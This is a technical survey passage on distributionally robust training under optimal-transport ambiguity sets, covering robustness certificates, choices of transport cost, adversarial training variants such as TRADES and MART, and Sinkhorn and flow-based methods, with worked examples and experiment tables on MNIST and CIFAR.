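In the two-point example with γ = 5.5, the certificate is 2.75 + 5.5ρ. At ρ = 0.05 it equals the true worst case, 3.025. At ρ = 0.2 it is 3.85, while the true worst case is 3.6. At ρ = 0 it is 2.75, while the clean risk is 2.5.

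The theorem adds an error term of order √(d/n), which holds for all models at once, to cover the clean distribution P0 instead of the sample. For a network with a million parameters (d) and the 60,000 training images of MNIST (n), √(d/n) is about 4 before constants. Guessing among ten digits at random gives a cross-entropy of 2.3, so such a certificate would be worthless. Sinha and colleagues concede that the term may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out of their graphs. They suggest computing the certificate directly on test data, which requires no error term but covers only shifts of those test points.

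The certificate also relies on the search finding the maximum that defines the penalised loss. If the search stops at a lower peak, it returns too small a value, and the supposed upper bound may lie below the true worst case. Strong concavity prevents this because a strongly concave function has only one peak.

The certificate limits the error rate only indirectly, through the loss. A misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because the model gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2. A certified loss of 0.2 therefore means an error rate of at most 0.2/0.69, or about 29%.

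### Experiments at moderate prices

The first test used artificial points in a plane, labelled as inside or outside a circle, with the points near the circle removed. About 70% of the points were inside, so a robust classifier should move its boundary outwards. With γ = 2, which was high enough for strong concavity on the training data, a small ELU network learned an evenly rounded boundary further out than those from ERM and FGSM training. The ReLU network's boundary also moved outwards but was lopsided.

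On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues trained a small convolutional ELU network with squared Euclidean cost and γ ≈ 0.37. With this γ, the adversary's maximisation problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. They compared their method with ERM and training on FGSM, iterated FGSM and PGD attacks, all limited in Euclidean distance. Every model classified more than 99% of unaltered test images correctly. Under PGD attacks, whether their size was measured by Euclidean distance or by largest pixel change, all the adversarially trained networks had lower error than the ERM network, and the network trained with Sinha and colleagues' method had the lowest.

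They lowered the transport penalty on the attack until each network misread a handwritten 8. The altered image that their network misread as a 3 also looked like a 3 to a person. They attribute their network's robustness to smaller loss gradients around the data.

The method also applies to an agent that learns by trial and error. In a simulation in which an agent balances a pole on a cart, the adversary shifted the state that followed each action towards a lower reward, at a price. Sinha and colleagues then changed the physics and counted how many steps the pole stayed up, to a maximum of 400:

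| Environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These are averages over 1,000 trials. The robust agent also learned faster in the unchanged environment, perhaps because the adversary made it explore more. The only comparison was with an ordinary agent, because there was no obvious way to choose a matching ε for the other attacks.

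### Where the guarantee holds, the adversary barely moves

The MNIST price of 0.37 was far below anything the curvature bound could justify. In an appendix to the 2020 version, Sinha and colleagues trained at a range of prices, including some high enough for the guarantee, and measured test error under PGD attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel:

| Training | Upper bound on L | No attack | Changes up to 0.05 | Changes up to 0.10 |
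|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.97 million | 1.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
| γ = 1 | 1.23 million | 1.5% | 11.2% | 48.4% |
| γ = 100 | 1.81 million | 1.5% | 91.6% | 100% |
| γ = 1 million | 1.97 million | 1.5% | 96.6% | 100% |
| γ = 10 million | 1.97 million | 1.5% | 96.6% | 100% |

Only the last two values of γ exceed half the bound, and at those values the result is the same as with ERM because the adversary hardly moves the images. The useful robustness came at γ = 1, where the theory gives no guarantee. The true curvature may be much lower than the bound, but nobody had a way to show this for the whole network.

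Penalising large weights during training lowered the bound but hurt accuracy. With the strongest penalty, the bound fell to about 800 and the error on unaltered images rose to about 12%. Training at γ = 1,000 then gave 43.6% error for changes of up to 0.05, compared with 43.3% for ERM with the same penalty. They couldn't easily find a setting that combined the guarantee, good accuracy and more robustness than ERM.

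They had the same problem with photographs of 120 dog breeds. The bound for ResNet-50, a much larger network, was too large to be useful even with smooth activations. They therefore froze most of the network and let the adversary alter only the features that the frozen layers extracted from each image. The bound for the remaining layers was 822.5, and they set γ to 100,000. When they instead trained the whole network on altered pixels, with γ = 1 and no guarantee, it was competitive with the other methods.

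### Larger attacks

Halving the transport penalty for MNIST to about 0.18 let the adversary move the data further. Strong concavity then failed for more than 10% of the training images, and the differences between the training methods became less clear.

When its rivals trained against large attacks that limited the change to each pixel, the method had higher error than they did under large attacks, especially attacks of that kind. It was still more accurate on unaltered images and under imperceptible attacks. The higher error is partly because the method trained against a different adversary, whose transport cost is squared Euclidean distance and who therefore concentrates changes on a subset of the pixels.

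A transport cost equal to the square of the largest pixel change would match the attack better, but it doesn't curve in every direction, so the concavity argument fails. The paper instead proposes a heuristic search that takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then trims the largest pixel changes to a common limit. The results followed a similar pattern.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi narrowed their claims over time. In *Certifiable Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, a 2017 workshop version, they wrote that the method matched or outperformed heuristic approaches on supervised learning tasks. They presented the work as a talk at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and the conference text describes the method as another heuristic when budgets are large. The abstract of the 2020 version limits the original claim to imperceptible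 perturbations.

### Certifying accuracy by adding noise

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, avoid curvature altogether. They add random noise to every input before classifying it, and bound how much the accuracy of this noisy classifier can change. If the data shift by at most ε in W_1 distance, with labels fixed, then

|accuracy before the shift − accuracy after it| ≤ ψ(ε).

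The function ψ depends only on the noise. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate and distance is Euclidean, then ψ(ε) = erf(ε/(2√2·σ)), where erf is the error function.

The proof of the bound starts with two inputs a distance r apart, with noise added to both. The total variation distance between the two resulting distributions is at most ψ(r), so any classifier's accuracies on them differ by at most ψ(r). The mean distance under the transport plan is at most ε, and ψ is concave and increasing, so the average of ψ(r) over the plan is at most ψ(ε).

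If the average shift is half of σ, ψ is about 0.197, so a noisy classifier that is right 90% of the time is still right at least 70% of the time after any such shift. If the average shift equals σ, the guarantee drops to about 52%. More noise makes ψ smaller but usually makes the classifier less accurate before any shift.

The guarantee holds for any network, including ReLU networks, and applies directly to accuracy. The only unknown is the noisy classifier's accuracy on clean data, which the learner can estimate using one noise sample per test image. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives 99.9% confidence that the estimate is at most 1.9 percentage points too high.

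Kumar and colleagues can also measure distance by the settings of an image transformation. A colour shift, for instance, multiplies the red, green and blue channels by different factors, which changes every pixel and so is large in Euclidean distance. They count it as small if the factors are close to 1, and add the noise to the factors instead of the pixels. The method requires that applying two transformations in a row has the same effect as applying one with their settings added together.

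On CIFAR-10 images with shifted colour, hue or brightness, the certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of an undefended network. The comparison favours the undefended network, because it was tested on random shifts rather than the worst ones.

### Certificates from the slope of the network

For p = 1, the slope penalty also gives a certificate. However, the usual estimate of a network's steepest slope, found by multiplying the layers' stretching factors, is far too large for deep networks. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, compute a sharper estimate for ReLU networks. A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions of the input space, so its steepest slope is the largest slope on any region.

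They also give a lower bound on the worst case. The order-1 adversary gains most by moving a little mass very far, so a steep region helps the adversary only if a point can move through it in a straight line forever without leaving. In their example, the only data point is at 2, and the loss has slope 1 between 0 and 1 and slope 1/2 from 1 upwards. The steepest slope is 1, but an adversary with radius ε can raise the loss by only ε/2. The upper and lower bounds coincide if a point can move forever in the steepest direction of the steepest region without leaving it. They give an example of this in a network with two inputs and eight hidden units, but note that checking every region is impractical in general.

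For smooth networks, Le and colleagues state a similar pair of bounds, with the lower one based on the steepest slope anywhere. That lower bound cannot hold for every differentiable network and every ε, because it grows without limit as ε increases, while a network with bounded outputs has a bounded loss. The upper bound doesn't have this problem, and they extend it to Transformers, the networks behind large language models. For a Transformer with H layers and inputs of dimension n, their explicit bound on the slope grows at least as fast as n^(H/2), or n⁶ for 12 layers.

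## From 2018: how the adversary's cost is chosen

Every guarantee about a transport ball depends on the ground cost, which the learner has to choose. When the labels are fixed, the usual choice is

c(x, x0) = ‖x − x0‖^p.

The norm determines how the adversary spreads a change over the coordinates of one input, and the order p determines how the adversary spreads the budget over the data points.

To see the effect of the norm, suppose that a model has three inputs and that its loss rises by 4, 2 and 1 per unit increase in each. The best way to move a data point a distance of 0.1 is then:

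| Norm | Distance it measures | Best change | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any input | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.70 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean distance | 0.087, 0.044, 0.022 | 0.46 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.40 |

The ℓ∞ norm suits an attacker who adds faint noise to a whole photograph, and the ℓ1 norm suits one who changes a few values a lot, for example by falsifying one entry in a form.

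In the earlier four-point example, raising p from 1 to infinity lowered the worst-case error rate from 81.25% to 50%. The order p also affects whether a worst-case distribution exists. For p > 1, *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (2026) assumes that the transport cost grows faster than the loss, which guarantees that one exists. It treats p = 1 separately because the loss and the cost can then both grow linearly.

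The shape of the transport cost also affects training time. *Optimal Transport Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Blanchet, Murthy and Zhang, 2018) studies models that are linear in the data, with convex losses and costs that curve upwards around each data point. It shows that training these models against the adversary can take about as many samples and steps as ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

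### Labels and patches

To let the adversary change labels as well as inputs, the learner adds a charge κ for each unit of mass whose label changes:

c((x, y), (x0, y0)) = ‖x − x0‖^p + κ·1[y ≠ y0],

where the last factor is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they are the same. An infinite κ fixes the labels. This suits an attacker who alters photographs slightly, since a faint change to a picture of a panda doesn't stop it being a picture of a panda.

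A finite κ allows for label noise, or mistakes in the data's labels. An adversary with budget ρ can change at most a share ρ/κ of the labels, so with ρ = 0.01 and κ = 0.5 the limit is 2%. Moving points and changing labels draw on the same budget, and the adversary chooses whichever does more damage per unit of cost. With two classes and p = 1, the cost of making a correctly classified point misclassified is its distance to the decision boundary or κ, whichever is lower. In the four-point example with κ = 0.5, flipping the label of the furthest point has a cost of 0.5, compared with 0.8 for moving it, and the worst-case error rate rises from 81.25% to 85%.

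An infinite cost can also confine an attack to one part of an image. If M is the set of pixels that the attacker can reach, the cost is

c(x, x0) = ‖x − x0‖^p if x and x0 are the same outside M, and ∞ otherwise.

Computing this attack is easy, because the search only has to set the gradient to zero outside M.

Distance inside M is a poor measure of the effort needed to put a sticker on a road sign, since one printed pattern is as easy to make as another. A better choice is a cost of 1 for any change inside M. The budget ρ then limits the share of images that can carry a sticker, so ρ = 0.01 allows stickers on one image in a hundred. If the attacker can also choose where to put the sticker, the cost is the lowest over all permitted positions.

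### Distance in a network's feature space

Some changes alter almost every pixel without altering what a picture shows. Giving a greyscale image a colour tint is one example. To make such changes cheap, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, measure distance between a network's internal descriptions of two images. Their cost is

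c((x, y), (x0, y0)) = ½‖g(x) − g(x0)‖² + ∞·1[y ≠ y0],

where g(x) is the output of the network's last hidden layer and the norm is Euclidean. These outputs are called features. The idea relies on earlier findings that images with similar features usually look alike to people.

Volpi and colleagues wanted a model trained on one source of data to work on unseen sources. In each of K rounds, the learner trains the network briefly, then takes 15 gradient steps on each image to raise the loss minus γ times the cost, and adds the altered images to the data set. After the last round, it trains on the enlarged set. Later rounds can start from already altered images, so the data can drift far even if each round moves them only slightly.

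For large γ, this adversary adds a penalty to the loss. If θ_j is the last layer's weight vector for class j and p_j is the probability that the model gives to that class, the penalised loss at an image with label y is approximately

ℓ + (1/2γ)·‖θ_y − Σ_j p_j·θ_j‖².

(The paper's theorem has 1/γ, but its proof gives 1/(2γ).) The penalty disappears when the model gives the correct class a probability of 1, whereas classical penalties pull all the weights towards zero, whatever the data.

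In the first experiment, the training data were 10,000 MNIST digits. The test sets were house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M), computer-generated digits (SYN) and digits from American postal envelopes (USPS). With γ = 1 and four rounds, the accuracies were:

| Test set | ERM | Feature-space adversary |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3% | 33.5% |
| MNIST-M | 54.8% | 58.4% |
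| SYN | 40.6% | 44.1% |
| USPS | 78.9% | 76.8% |

The method improved accuracy on the three datasets that look least like MNIST but reduced it on USPS, which looks most like MNIST. Its average accuracy on USPS was below ERM's at all 44 combinations of γ and K that Volpi and colleagues tried, although often by less than the variation between runs.

They also compared the feature cost with a pixel cost, using γ = 10,000 for both, and the feature cost performed better on unseen domains. But feature distance and pixel distance have different scales, so using the same γ doesn't make the two adversaries equally strong. Part of the difference in performance may come from the adversaries' strength rather than the kind of change they make.

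The second experiment used simulated driving scenes, in which the network labelled every pixel as road, car, building and so on. The score was the average percentage overlap between predicted and true regions. A network trained by ERM on night-time motorway scenes scored 11.7 on average in a New York-like city, and the feature-space method raised this to 20.5. With motorway training data, the method improved the score for all 50 combinations of training and test conditions.

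Training on the city in spring had the opposite result. The average score on motorway scenes fell from 15.8 to 13.5, and the method did worse than ERM in nine of the ten test conditions.

A feature cost also reflects the network's mistakes. GoogLeNet classified the altered panda image as a gibbon, so the image's features must have moved far enough to change the answer. A cost based on GoogLeNet's features would assign that attack a high transport cost, although no person can see the change. Feature costs are therefore better suited to changes of scene or style than to imperceptible attacks.

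### Costs learned from data

Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, fit the cost to the training data. They replace Euclidean distance with

d_Λ(x, x0) = √((x − x0)ᵀΛ(x − x0)),

where the matrix Λ sets how expensive each direction is, and they keep the labels fixed. To choose Λ, they take pairs of nearby data points and minimise the total squared distance between pairs with the same label. A constraint keeps the total squared distance between pairs with different labels at 1 or more. Movement then becomes cheap in directions that have little to do with the label and expensive in directions that separate the classes.

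For a linear classifier with logistic loss and p = 1, the earlier penalty ε‖w‖_* becomes ε√(wᵀΛ⁻¹w). Suppose Λ is diagonal with two entries, 4 for an informative input and 0.25 for an uninformative one. A weight of 1 on the informative input alone gives a penalty of 0.5ε, while the same weight on the uninformative input alone gives 2ε. This pushes the learner to rely on the informative input. Statisticians already used such penalties, under the name adaptive regularisation, and the transport cost gives a way to choose their coefficients.

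Blanchet and colleagues tested the method on six public data sets, with 20 to 150 training points and 200 random splits for each. They compared it with logistic regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which is the same as training against an order-1 adversary with an ℓ∞ cost. The learned cost gave a lower average test loss on all six data sets. Its accuracy was 2.5 to 8.7 percentage points higher on four of them, and 1.1 and 0.3 points lower on the other two.

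With so little data, the estimate of Λ may be poor. A follow-up paper, *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017), therefore uses robust optimisation to fit the cost as well.

These costs are meant to improve accuracy on new data from the same source. They are a poor model of an attacker, because informative inputs are not necessarily harder for an attacker to change than uninformative ones. If an email filter relies heavily on one word, a spammer can delete that word as easily as any other.

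### PGD training, TRADES and MART as special cases

By 2022, the strongest defences against pointwise attacks used losses that did not fit the framework of Sinha and colleagues. TRADES, for example, penalises differences between the model's predictions on the clean and attacked images. Its loss therefore depends on both images, whereas the loss in the usual transport problem depends only on the attacked one.

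Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, solved this by storing the input twice. A clean data point becomes z0 = (x, x, y), and the adversary moves it to z = (x′, x″, y′). The cost is

c(z, z0) = d(x′, x) + ∞·d(x″, x) + ∞·1[y′ ≠ y].

The infinite terms force x″ = x and y′ = y, so the adversary can change only the first copy. The loss can then compare x′ with the untouched original. Let h(x) be the model's predicted probabilities, h_y(x) the probability of the correct label, CE the cross-entropy and β a weight that the learner chooses. The three losses are:

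- **PGD training:** CE(h(x), y) + β·CE(h(x′), y)
- **TRADES:** CE(h(x), y) + β·KL(h(x′), h(x))
- **MART:** BCE(h(x), y) + β·(1 − h_y(x))·KL(h(x′), h(x))

BCE is the cross-entropy plus a term that grows with the probability of the most likely wrong label. The factor 1 − h_y(x) makes MART give more weight to images for which the model assigns the correct label a low probability. This version differs slightly from the original MART, which chooses its attacks by cross-entropy.

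To recover the standard methods, Bui and colleagues set the average budget to ε and replace d(x′, x) with a cost that equals d(x′, x) up to a distance of ε and is infinite beyond it. Since no permitted move costs more than ε, the average cannot exceed ε, so the shared budget never restricts the adversary. The adversary can move each image to the worst point within a distance of ε, as in the pointwise problem.

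Bui and colleagues' proof uses the duality theorem and lets γ fall to zero, like the earlier argument for a cost that is zero up to ε and infinite beyond it.

For training, they soften the infinite wall into a steep slope. Up to ε, the cost is the distance, and beyond ε it is ε + (d − ε)/τ. On CIFAR-10 they recommend τ = 4/255, which makes each unit of movement beyond ε about 64 times as expensive as one within it. Each step of training has three parts:

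1. Alternate between steps that raise the loss and steps that pull the image back towards the original, with a pull proportional to γ.
2. Lower γ if the average cost in the batch is below ε, and raise it if the cost is above.
3. Update the model on the altered images.

The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for 1,000 test images. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. The pixel limits were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100.

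| Method | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, distributional | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, distributional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 42.5% | 44.8% | 39.3% | 41.9% |
| TRADES | 49.1% | 49.9% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| MART | 48.2% | 49.1% | 44.8% | 48.5% |

With 1,000 images, each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. But the distributional version did better in all six comparisons. On a larger network and all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the gains were 0.9 points for PGD training, 0.6 for TRADES and 0.5 for AWP, a method that also perturbs the network's weights.

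The largest gains came on MNIST when the attack had a larger perturbation limit than in training. Bui and colleagues trained models at ε = 0.3 and attacked them using PGD at ε = 0.375. The distributional versions raised accuracy from 6.8% to 79.2% for PGD training and from 5.8% to 95.1% for TRADES. These tests used only PGD, so accuracy might be much lower under a stronger attack.

Whether sharing a budget produced the gains is less clear. In an appendix, Bui and colleagues report that γ fell to zero during training whatever its starting value. At γ = 0, distance carries no penalty and nothing links one image's movement to another's. They attribute the improvement to the soft boundary, which let 78% of pixel changes end slightly beyond ε. A larger radius alone doesn't explain the result. Raising ε from 0.031 to 0.034 in standard PGD training improved average accuracy over six attack sizes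 by 0.75 points, compared with 3.08 for their method, and raising it to 0.037 gave no improvement.

They also measured distance differently in the search and in the budget. On CIFAR-10, the step back towards the original image used Euclidean distance because the gradient of the ℓ∞ distance involves only one pixel, as Staib and Jegelka had pointed out. The update of γ still used ℓ∞. The experiments therefore support the training procedure more than the particular cost in the theorem.

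### Moving brightness within one image

The phrase "Wasserstein adversarial example" usually refers to an attack that changes a single image, rather than one that moves the data distribution. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) treats an image as a distribution of pixel brightness, scaled to sum to 1, and the attacker moves brightness from one pixel to another. A radius of 0.1 allows the attacker to move 10% of the image's brightness by one pixel.

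Every image has its own limit, so this is a pointwise adversary with an unusual distance. In the transport balls described so far, the mass is the probability of whole data points, and an image is a single location. Wong and colleagues make the same distinction and describe the work of Sinha and colleagues as relevant but orthogonal to theirs. One could combine the two approaches by using the distance between images as the ground cost and sharing a budget across the data set.

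The new distance changes which attacks count as small. Shifting a picture one pixel to the right can completely change individual pixel values, but the Wasserstein distance is small because all the brightness moves only a short way. Making every pixel slightly greyer is a small change in ℓ∞, but can be a large one in Wasserstein distance if brightness has to move across the image.

After each gradient step, the attack must project the image back into the allowed set, which is itself a transport problem. Wong and colleagues solve an approximate version quickly by adding an entropy term and moving brightness only to nearby pixels. With a radius of 0.1, their attack reduced a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 76%, and accuracy on unaltered images was 80.7%.

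The 76% is probably too high. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) measured the exact distances after the approximate projection and found that they were always much smaller than the allowed radius, so the attack was considerably weaker than it could have been.

### Shifts that the cost makes expensive

The main objection to transport-based robustness is that it protects only against shifts with a low transport cost, while real changes in data may have a high one. The certificate from weak duality, which is the average penalised loss plus γρ, loosens quickly as the budget ρ grows. Suppose the cost is squared Euclidean distance, γ = 1 and each of the 3,072 values in a colour image becomes 0.1 brighter. This shift has a cost of 3,072 × 0.1² = 30.7, so the certified upper bound on cross-entropy is more than 30, compared with a cross-entropy of 2.3 for random guessing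 among ten categories. Turning a single value from black to full brightness has a cost of only 1, although it matters far less to a person than a change in lighting.

Robustness can also suffer when the transport cost uses a different norm from the attack. Bui and colleagues tested Sinha and colleagues' method, with its squared Euclidean cost, against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. On CIFAR-10 with γ = 1, it classified 86.7% of unaltered images correctly and 32.6% under AutoAttack. Standard PGD training, which used the same norm as the attack, scored 86.4% on unaltered images and 42.5% under attack. Lowering γ to 0.1 raised the accuracy of Sinha and colleagues' method under attack to 45.2% but reduced its accuracy on unaltered images to 71.6%. The two methods differ in more than the norm, so the mismatch may explain only part of the gap.

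Protection sometimes carries over from one cost to another. When Wong and colleagues moved brightness between pixels to attack a network trained with a certified defence against ℓ∞ changes, its accuracy fell only from 66% to 61%. But even before the attack, the network was much less accurate than an ordinary one, and they found that such protection did not transfer in every case.

The results on USPS and on the New York-like city in spring show that a cost designed for realistic changes can still fail to help, but not exactly why. Volpi and colleagues suggest that their method prepares the network for distant domains but does worse on close ones, in which case the transport cost from the training data to USPS may have been low. A guarantee would not rule out the drop in accuracy, because it limits how large the loss can be but does not promise an improvement over ERM. The experiments did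 not measure the transport cost from the training data to each test set, which would help to test this explanation.

Defenders of the approach can reply that an explicit cost is at least open to inspection. Anyone can calculate the transport cost of a change in lighting, see that the result is absurd and choose another cost function. Kumar and colleagues did something similar when they measured a colour shift by its settings instead of its pixels. ERM, by contrast, has no stated set of shifts to examine.

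This reply is convincing for simple costs. It is weaker for learned ones, because a person can't read a distance computed by millions of network weights the way they can read a matrix with ten entries. Inspecting a cost also doesn't reveal which shifts will happen. Volpi and colleagues had no data from the unseen domains, so they could not choose γ by cross-validation. They instead trained several models with different values of γ and used whichever was most confident about each test image.

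### Text

Text has no obvious ground cost. Pixel values can change slightly without altering what a picture shows, but a sentence can only change by whole characters or words, and changing just one can reverse its meaning.

Edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, is easy to compute but is a poor measure of difference in meaning. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is unsafe" differ by two letters. "The medicine does no harm" means nearly the same as the first sentence but is many edits away. If the adversary changes "safe" to "unsafe" and the label stays fixed, a model that reads the altered sentence correctly is counted as wrong.

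The alternative is to compare embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents words or sentences. Embeddings allow gradient steps, but most points between two embeddings don't correspond to any text. Words with opposite meanings, such as "hot" and "cold", can also have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts. As with images, mistakes made by the network that computes the distance also affect the distance.

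*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026), a survey of optimisation methods, lists robust training of language models on human preferences with either a Wasserstein or a KL set. Only the Wasserstein set requires a ground cost, in this case a distance between texts, because the KL set just reweights the data.

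## From 2021: solving the adversary's problem when movement is cheap

Sinha and colleagues got their most useful robustness when the transport penalty γ was too low for their guarantee, which requires a γ high enough that the adversary's objective has a single peak. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) doubt that so high a γ is ever practical for a neural network. Computing a network's steepest slope exactly is already NP-hard, and the guarantee requires bounding its curvature, which is usually harder.

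The net value of moving z0 to z is ℓ(z) − γ·c(z, z0), and the penalised loss at z0 is the maximum net value over all z. At useful values of γ, the net value has many peaks, and the starting point z0 determines which one gradient ascent climbs. The attack's shortfall is the average difference, over starting points, between the maximum net value and the net value the attack reaches.

More training does not make up for this. For losses that are convex in the parameters, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues bound the gap between the averaged model's worst-case penalised risk and the lowest achievable value. After H training steps, the bound is the sum of a term that falls as 1/√H and the average shortfall of the attacks.

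Some attacks from 2023 onwards avoid the search by treating the loss as linear, which works only for small moves. For larger moves, researchers have tried sampling destinations, learning one map for all the data, and reusing destinations found for one data point with others.

### Sampling the worst case

Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, replaced the Wasserstein distance with the Sinkhorn distance, which adds an entropy term to the transport cost. The term makes it cheaper to spread mass over many destinations than to concentrate it on one. At a fixed price, the adversary then chooses a distribution q of destinations for each data point, to maximise

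(average net value under q) + τ × (entropy of q),

where τ sets the strength of the entropy term. The best q is a Gibbs distribution, with density proportional to exp(net value/τ), and the maximum in the penalised loss becomes

τ·log ∫ exp( (ℓ(z) − γ·c(z, z0))/τ ) dz.

Suppose the adversary has only two destinations, with net values of 1.0 and 0.8. With τ = 1 it sends 55% of the mass to the better one, and with τ = 0.1 it sends 88%. As τ falls to zero, all the mass goes there, which recovers the original problem.

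An integral can be estimated from random samples, so the learner no longer has to find the highest peak. But the logarithm makes such estimates biased. If the quantity inside is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the logarithm of its average is 0.69, while the logarithm of a single sample averages 0.55. Wang and colleagues designed a training method, stochastic mirror descent, that works with biased gradients. They prove that it needs nearly as few samples as ERM, for both smooth and nonsmooth losses.

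The Sinkhorn worst case also spreads smoothly over the space, whereas the ordinary transport ball with N data points has a worst case on at most N + 1 locations, if one exists at all. Wang and colleagues consider the smooth distribution more plausible in practice. *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, 2025) samples from it directly by treating the search for each point's distribution as a sampling problem nested inside training. The learner gets the robust model and the worst-case distribution together, and can use the distribution for stress tests.

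High-dimensional data cause two difficulties, the first of which is noise. Where the loss is flat and the cost is squared Euclidean distance, the Gibbs distribution is a Gaussian around the data point with variance τ/(2γ) in every coordinate. For a colour image with 3,072 values, γ = 30 and τ = 0.05, the noise has a typical length of 1.6, three times the size of a standard Euclidean attack on such images.

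The other is that samplers get stuck much as gradient ascent does. A sampler that takes small noisy steps uphill rarely crosses the valley between two distant peaks. In 2025, Zusen Xu and Jia-Jie Zhu proposed a remedy based on the Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao (WFR) geometry, which combines moving mass with reweighting it. Each data point gets a cloud of particles that climb the net value, while weight shifts from particles with low net value to those with high net value. Mass can therefore pass from a low peak to a high one without crossing the valley, if a particle has already reached the high one.

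### Learning one map for all the data

A worst case made of separate points has another drawback. It specifies where each training point goes but gives no destination for a new one. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, therefore look for a transport map T, a function that assigns a destination to every possible input. Their method, FlowDRO, maximises

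average of [ ℓ(T(x)) − γ‖T(x) − x‖² ]

over all maps. Nothing is lost by ruling out plans that split mass if the clean distribution has a density. Brenier's theorem then guarantees that the cheapest plan under squared Euclidean cost is a map.

FlowDRO represents T as a flow. A neural network gives a velocity for each position and time, and T(x) is where a point that starts at x ends up after one unit of time. Training adds the flow in blocks:

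1. Train the first block to raise the average net value of the data it moves.
2. Pass the data through the trained block, and train the next block from the new positions.
3. Repeat until the attack is strong enough, then join the blocks into one map.

Each block is penalised only for its own movement. Because the transport cost grows with the square of the distance, three equal steps in a straight line have a third of the total cost of one step covering the same distance, so adding blocks lowers the effective penalty. The final map therefore does not solve the penalised problem at the γ used for each block.

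Xu and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with three blocks, working in the 192-dimensional space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They gave PGD the same average squared Euclidean change to the images:

| Attack | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| PGD, Euclidean limit | 61.4% | 6.2 |
| PGD, limit on each pixel | 41.6% | 10.5 |
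| FlowDRO | 24.2% | 32.3 |

Part of FlowDRO's lead should come from moving some images further than others, which PGD cannot do. But the Euclidean PGD attack also looks poorly optimised. An attack with a limit on each pixel usually changes nearly every pixel by the full amount, so all its images move about the same Euclidean distance. A good Euclidean attack could therefore have found the same images. Xu and colleagues add that FlowDRO changes the content of the images more meaningfully. If so, some of the original labels may no longer be correct.

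To train a robust model, they alternate several updates of the map with one update of the classifier. They compared this method with Sinha and colleagues' on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The flow-trained classifiers did slightly better under small PGD attacks in all but one case, and had much lower error under larger attacks.

The flow does not remove the local peaks. Its objective is not convex in the network's weights, so training can still settle on a poor map.

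### Destinations that should not cross

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found a property that every best map must have, however many peaks the loss has. Suppose a map sends a to a′ and b to b′, and the cost is squared Euclidean distance. The map is cyclically monotone on these two points if swapping their destinations would not lower the total cost:

‖a − a′‖² + ‖b − b′‖² ≤ ‖a − b′‖² + ‖b − a′‖².

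For more points, reshuffling the destinations must not lower the total cost. On a line, this means the points stay in order. The wasteful plan in the first worked example broke this rule by sending 0 to 2 and 2 to 1, at a total squared cost of 5. Swapping the destinations lowers the total to 1.

A best map obeys the rule because no point would have a higher net value at another point's destination. When we add up these inequalities for any reshuffling of the destinations, the losses cancel because the same destinations appear on both sides. The remaining inequality shows that reshuffling cannot lower the total cost. If the adversary cannot change labels, the losses cancel only between points with the same label, so the rule applies within each class.

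Running gradient ascent on each point separately also keeps the points in order on a line, if the steps are small enough. Two points about to cross would have the same loss gradient where they met, and the pull back towards their different starting positions would separate them. In two dimensions, points can go around each other.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give an example with the loss

200·exp(−(x − 6)²/64 − (y − 2)²) + 500·exp(−(x + 6)²/64 − (y + 2)²).

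Its graph has two long, narrow ridges. The lower one runs along y = 2 and is highest at x = 6, on the right. The higher one runs along y = −2 and is highest at x = −6, on the left. The data points are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and γ = 3. Gradient ascent takes each point up the nearest ridge and then along it, so the left-hand point moves right and the right-hand point moves left. The net values follow from the formula:

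| Destination of (−1, 1) | Destination of (1, −1) | Average loss | Average cost | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.17, 1.98) | (−3.96, −2.00) | 313.7 | 18.3 | 258.8 |
| (−3.96, −2.00) | (2.17, 1.98) | 313.7 | 14.0 | 271.7 |
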